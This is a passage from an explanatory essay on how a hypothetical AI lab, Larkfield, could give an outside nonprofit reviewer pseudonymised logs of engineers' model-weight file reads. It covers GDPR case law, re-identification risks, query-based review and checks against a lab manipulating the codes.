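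4. The program erases the combined key. The nonprofit gets the coded log, and each keyholder keeps one string.

The entry from the Tuesday evening in November now looks like this:

`2026-11-17 21:42:08 | c-7F3A | laptop d-19C2 | READ shard-031 | 48.2 GB | reason: evaluation | approved by c-B804 on d-5E60`

The key has to be random, like the number Larkfield adds to each entry in its hash chain, or someone could find the person behind c-7F3A by trying every personnel number. Using the date would hardly help because it is easy to guess. A key of twenty random letters and digits has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values.

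To find a name, both keyholders enter their strings, and the program recalculates the forty engineers' codes until it finds a match. This means Larkfield doesn't have to store a list of names and codes, which would itself be personal data. The outside lawyer who decides when the keyholders disagree needs to hold a sealed copy of both strings.

How often the codes should change depends on what the reviewer needs to check. The EDPB advises controllers to send no codes unless the recipient has to connect records, and to use long-lasting codes only where the purpose requires them. Codes that change daily are enough to check approvals, but they would make someone who reads one new file a week for 90 days look like thirteen people. Larkfield could keep one set of codes for the whole review and create a new set for the next, so that the nonprofit can't track anyone for years. These codes should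 also differ from the ones Larkfield's own analysts see, because an analyst who mentions a code from an old investigation could otherwise reveal whose it is.

### Whether coded entries are personal data for the reviewer

The coded entries remain personal data for Larkfield, which can still identify everyone. Whether they are personal data for the nonprofit depends on the Court of Justice of the EU's ruling of 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Court's press release on the case is *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU authority for failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names, without having told the commenters it would do so. Several complained to the European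 Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in EU institutions.

The court held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone. If the coding really prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty depends on whether the controller could identify them when it collected the data. The court sent the case back to the EU's General Court. The ruling applied the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

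Larkfield therefore has to tell its engineers about the nonprofit even if the nonprofit sees only codes, and it still needs a legal ground for the disclosure. The nonprofit might have fewer duties. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) gives the example of a hospital that sends coded patient records to a research institute, which decides independently how to use them. Whether those records are personal data for the institute depends on what the institute itself can find out. If it worked on the hospital's instructions, the hospital's knowledge would count instead. The independence that makes a reviewer credible may therefore also put it outside the GDPR, which would still apply to a reviewer that takes orders from the lab.

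Relying on this would be risky for the nonprofit, because it can ask the keyholders for names, a legal route to identification much like the one in *Breyer*. The nonprofit may also recognise people without asking, so Larkfield's contract should treat every coded entry as personal data.

The EDPB's position has shifted since its pseudonymisation draft, which predates the ruling and treats coded data as personal even when someone else holds the key. According to MLex, EDPB chair Anu Talus has since described the earlier approach as "absolute" and the current one as "more relative".

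In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject this, arguing that it went beyond the case law and would significantly narrow the concept. The member states did reject it. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) describes an interim text from September that left the definition alone but stated that coded data are not personal for an organisation that can't identify the individual. The member states' October position also keeps the definition and, as White reports, adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, so the existing definition applies. None of these versions would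 free Larkfield from the GDPR, because it can identify its own engineers.

### Fourteen reads out of 6,000

Suppose the nonprofit's review covers the 90 days from 1 November 2026 to 29 January 2027, in which the forty engineers opened weight files 6,000 times. The nonprofit compares each read with the approval system's records. A read passes if a different person, using a different laptop, approved it beforehand and the approval had not expired.

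Of the 6,000 reads, 5,986 pass. The other 14 have no valid approval because the request and approval came from the same laptop. All 14 were requested under code c-2D91 and approved under c-E340 on 9 December. The nonprofit first asks Larkfield, still using the codes, whether an emergency or a repair explains this. Larkfield's IT records show neither.

The nonprofit now sends the keyholders the fourteen entry numbers and explains why it has to interview the people involved. The keyholders check that the request covers nothing else and enter their strings together. The program shows two names, and the other 38 engineers are still identified only by their codes.

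Releasing a name can reveal far more than the fourteen reads. The average engineer left 150 entries in the 90 days, and once the nonprofit knows who c-2D91 is, it can read all of that engineer's entries as a record of their activity. Larkfield should therefore give the other 5,986 reads new codes before the keyholders release the names. This works only if the nonprofit has been working on a Larkfield machine and has no copy of the log with the old codes.

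In separate interviews, both engineers might say that one laptop broke and they shared the other for an afternoon. That would explain the entries, but they would still have broken the rule, since one person could have both made and approved the requests. If their stories differed, the nonprofit would have learned something it could not have learned from coded data.

### Questions that codes leave open

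| Question | What coded entries show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone read weights without approval? | Every read without a matching approval | The reason |
| How many people read weights? | The number of codes | People using a colleague's account |
| Did a leaver's account stay active? | Reads after the leaving date, if Larkfield adds that date under the same code | Who used the account |
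| Did people share an account? | One code active on two laptops at once | Who was at the keyboard |
| Does one person have two codes? | Two codes that always use the same laptop | Whether they belong to one person |
| Did an approver have a conflict of interest? | Two codes that always approve each other | Family ties, friendships and reporting lines |

Larkfield can close some of these gaps before it removes the names. An administrator may have one account for daily work and another for emergencies, so it matters that the program calculates codes from personnel numbers, not accounts. Larkfield can also add a field that shows whether the approver reports to the person making the request. Neither an added field nor a list of names would show that two engineers are close friends.

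Codes also let the nonprofit check whether approvers really review requests. If c-B804 approved 200 requests and typically spent three seconds on each, the approval rule is mostly a formality, and the nonprofit can establish this without knowing who c-B804 is.

### Recognising one engineer among forty

An analyst at the nonprofit trying to identify the engineer behind another code, c-58D0, could start with the dates of its entries. There are entries on 26 November, when most of the San Francisco office is off for Thanksgiving, and none on 6 January, a public holiday in Munich but not in London. Together with the usual working hours, this suggests one of the 12 Munich engineers. Three of them often work in the evening, and only one of those three works on training, the category logged for this code. The analyst might then find the engineer's name in a conference biography or on a professional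 networking page.

Larkfield has three offices. With, say, two shifts and five projects, there are 30 combinations of office, shift and project for its forty engineers. If the engineers were spread over these at random, about 11 would be alone in their combination (40 × (29/30)³⁹), and most of the others would share theirs with only one or two colleagues.

Engineer u-2291 is even easier to identify in this example. Larkfield suspended the engineer's access on 23 November, so the entries under c-7F3A stop that day. Anyone who heard about the suspension can work out whose code it is.

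The EDPB's anonymisation draft has three tests for such data: whether someone can isolate one person's record, link it to other information, or infer something about a person from it. Data are anonymous if none of these is possible, and otherwise need further assessment. An overview on eh.at, an Austrian law firm's website, lists means of identification that may be relevant, including search engines, social media, other datasets and hired specialists. Larkfield's detailed log would fail at least the first two tests. Replacing names with codes protects engineers even less from an embedded reviewer with employee-like access, as METR has at Anthropic, if that access includes the staff directory and calendars.

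The contract's ban on identifying people helps, but an analyst could still recognise someone by accident. The EDPB treats reversing the codes without authorisation as a personal data breach, which the controller may have to report to the data protection authority. Larkfield can lower the risk by making the data coarser, though each step limits what the reviewer can check.

| Change to the log | What it hides | What the reviewer loses |
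|---|---|---|
| Dates without times | Shifts, breaks and time zones | Night-time reads, and whether approval came first |
| No stated reason | Projects | Whether the reason fits the file |
| New codes every week | Long absences and habits | Whether one person gradually read all forty files |
| No figures for groups under five | The two administrators and the three evening workers in Munich | The people with the most power or the fewest colleagues around |

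The last change has the most serious drawback. A reviewer worried about insiders will want to look at the administrators first. If one of two administrators was on holiday when the traffic cap was lifted, the reviewer can tell who lifted it, even if codes replace their names. Larkfield should accept that the nonprofit will recognise the administrators, tell them so, and give a separate justification for identifying them.

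The other losses are easier to limit. Instead of giving exact times, Larkfield can state that an approval came four minutes before the read, or that a read took place at night in the engineer's time zone. The nonprofit would have to check a sample to confirm that Larkfield calculated these fields correctly.

### Counts, on-site reading and observed queries

Larkfield could give the nonprofit only totals: 6,000 reads, 14 without valid approval, two codes involved. This exposes the engineers least, and a public report often needs nothing more. But small totals can still identify people. If Larkfield publishes one figure for all 40 engineers and another for the 38 who are not administrators, a reader can subtract to get the figure for the two administrators. A table showing that all three evening workers in Munich broke the approval rule reveals that each of them did, without naming anyone.

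The likely readers matter too. The EDPB's draft cites *OC v Commission*, in which the Court of Justice considered what investigative journalists could find out from an EU press release, because the release was meant for them. The nonprofit should likewise consider what the likely readers of its public report could find out before it mentions "two engineers in Munich".

Totals also require the most trust in the lab. With supervised on-site reading, the nonprofit sees the entries themselves on a Larkfield machine, while an employee makes sure nobody copies them. A reader may notice something that nobody thought to count, such as a strange pattern of file names. The disclosure still counts as processing, and analysts can remember what they read. On-site reading is also slow, since one person spending ten seconds on each entry needs almost 17 hours for 6,000 reads. If the nonprofit picks 300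 at random instead, it has only a 51% chance of seeing at least one of the fourteen (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

A query finds all fourteen in seconds. The nonprofit writes the query, and a Larkfield employee runs it on the full log while the nonprofit watches. The nonprofit receives only the result. The exact times and stated reasons can stay in the log, so this method avoids much of the information loss from coarser data. Somebody has to check each query before it runs, because a request for "everyone in Munich who read weights after 9 p.m. and never on Thursdays" would single out one person.

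Watching a screen does not prove that the database behind it is complete. The nonprofit can test completeness by asking an engineer to open a particular file at a time the nonprofit chooses, then checking whether the read appears in the log. It should do this several times without warning the people who run the log.

Larkfield would do best to combine these methods. Observed queries can cover all 6,000 reads, the nonprofit can read the fourteen exceptions and a random sample on site, and only totals need to leave the building.

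### A lab that controls the key

The most serious objection to coded logs is that the lab being checked also decides who gets which code. Larkfield could split one engineer's reads between two codes, so that neither code's entries cover the whole model. It could give a former employee the code of a current one. When the nonprofit asked for a name, Larkfield could name a loyal colleague who had prepared a convincing explanation. The two keyholders make this harder, but Larkfield chooses one of them and wrote the program that both use.

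A third party could hold the key instead. For example, a notary in Munich could receive the staff list and the log, run a program that the nonprofit had inspected, and keep the key. Larkfield then couldn't choose the codes or swap the names, and the notary's duty of secrecy would protect the engineers. The EDPB recommends a binding agreement between the recipient of coded data and whoever holds the key. The legal position of such intermediaries is still unclear, and participants at an event reported by EDPB (2026) asked the board for guidance on data trustees and trusted third parties. The nonprofit should not hold the key itself, because it could then identify all forty engineers.

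Larkfield could also commit to the secret key without a notary by giving the nonprofit a hash of it before the review. If a dispute arose, an independent expert could check the key against the hash and recalculate the code, so Larkfield couldn't quietly change which person the code stood for.

Neither measure helps if Larkfield removes entries before anyone codes them. A hash chain can reveal later deletions but not reads that the system never logged. The storage system provides a separate check because it counts the data it sends out without recording who requested it. If each read loads a full file of 48.2 gigabytes, 6,000 reads should total about 289 terabytes. Hiding 300 of them would leave a gap of more than 14 terabytes between the log and the storage counter. Larkfield could also falsify the counter, but it would need help from the people who run the storage.

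A few volunteer engineers could also ask the keyholders for their own codes, look through their entries on site and tell the nonprofit whether anything is missing or wrong. The nonprofit would learn only the volunteers' names. Engineers would have to be free to refuse, and Larkfield shouldn't pick the volunteers.

These checks could fail if the security team, the storage team and the keyholders all took part in a deception. A log with names would be no safer, because a lab that can assign a false code can also write a false name. Names help a reviewer mainly by identifying people to interview, and the nonprofit needed only two of the forty names for that.
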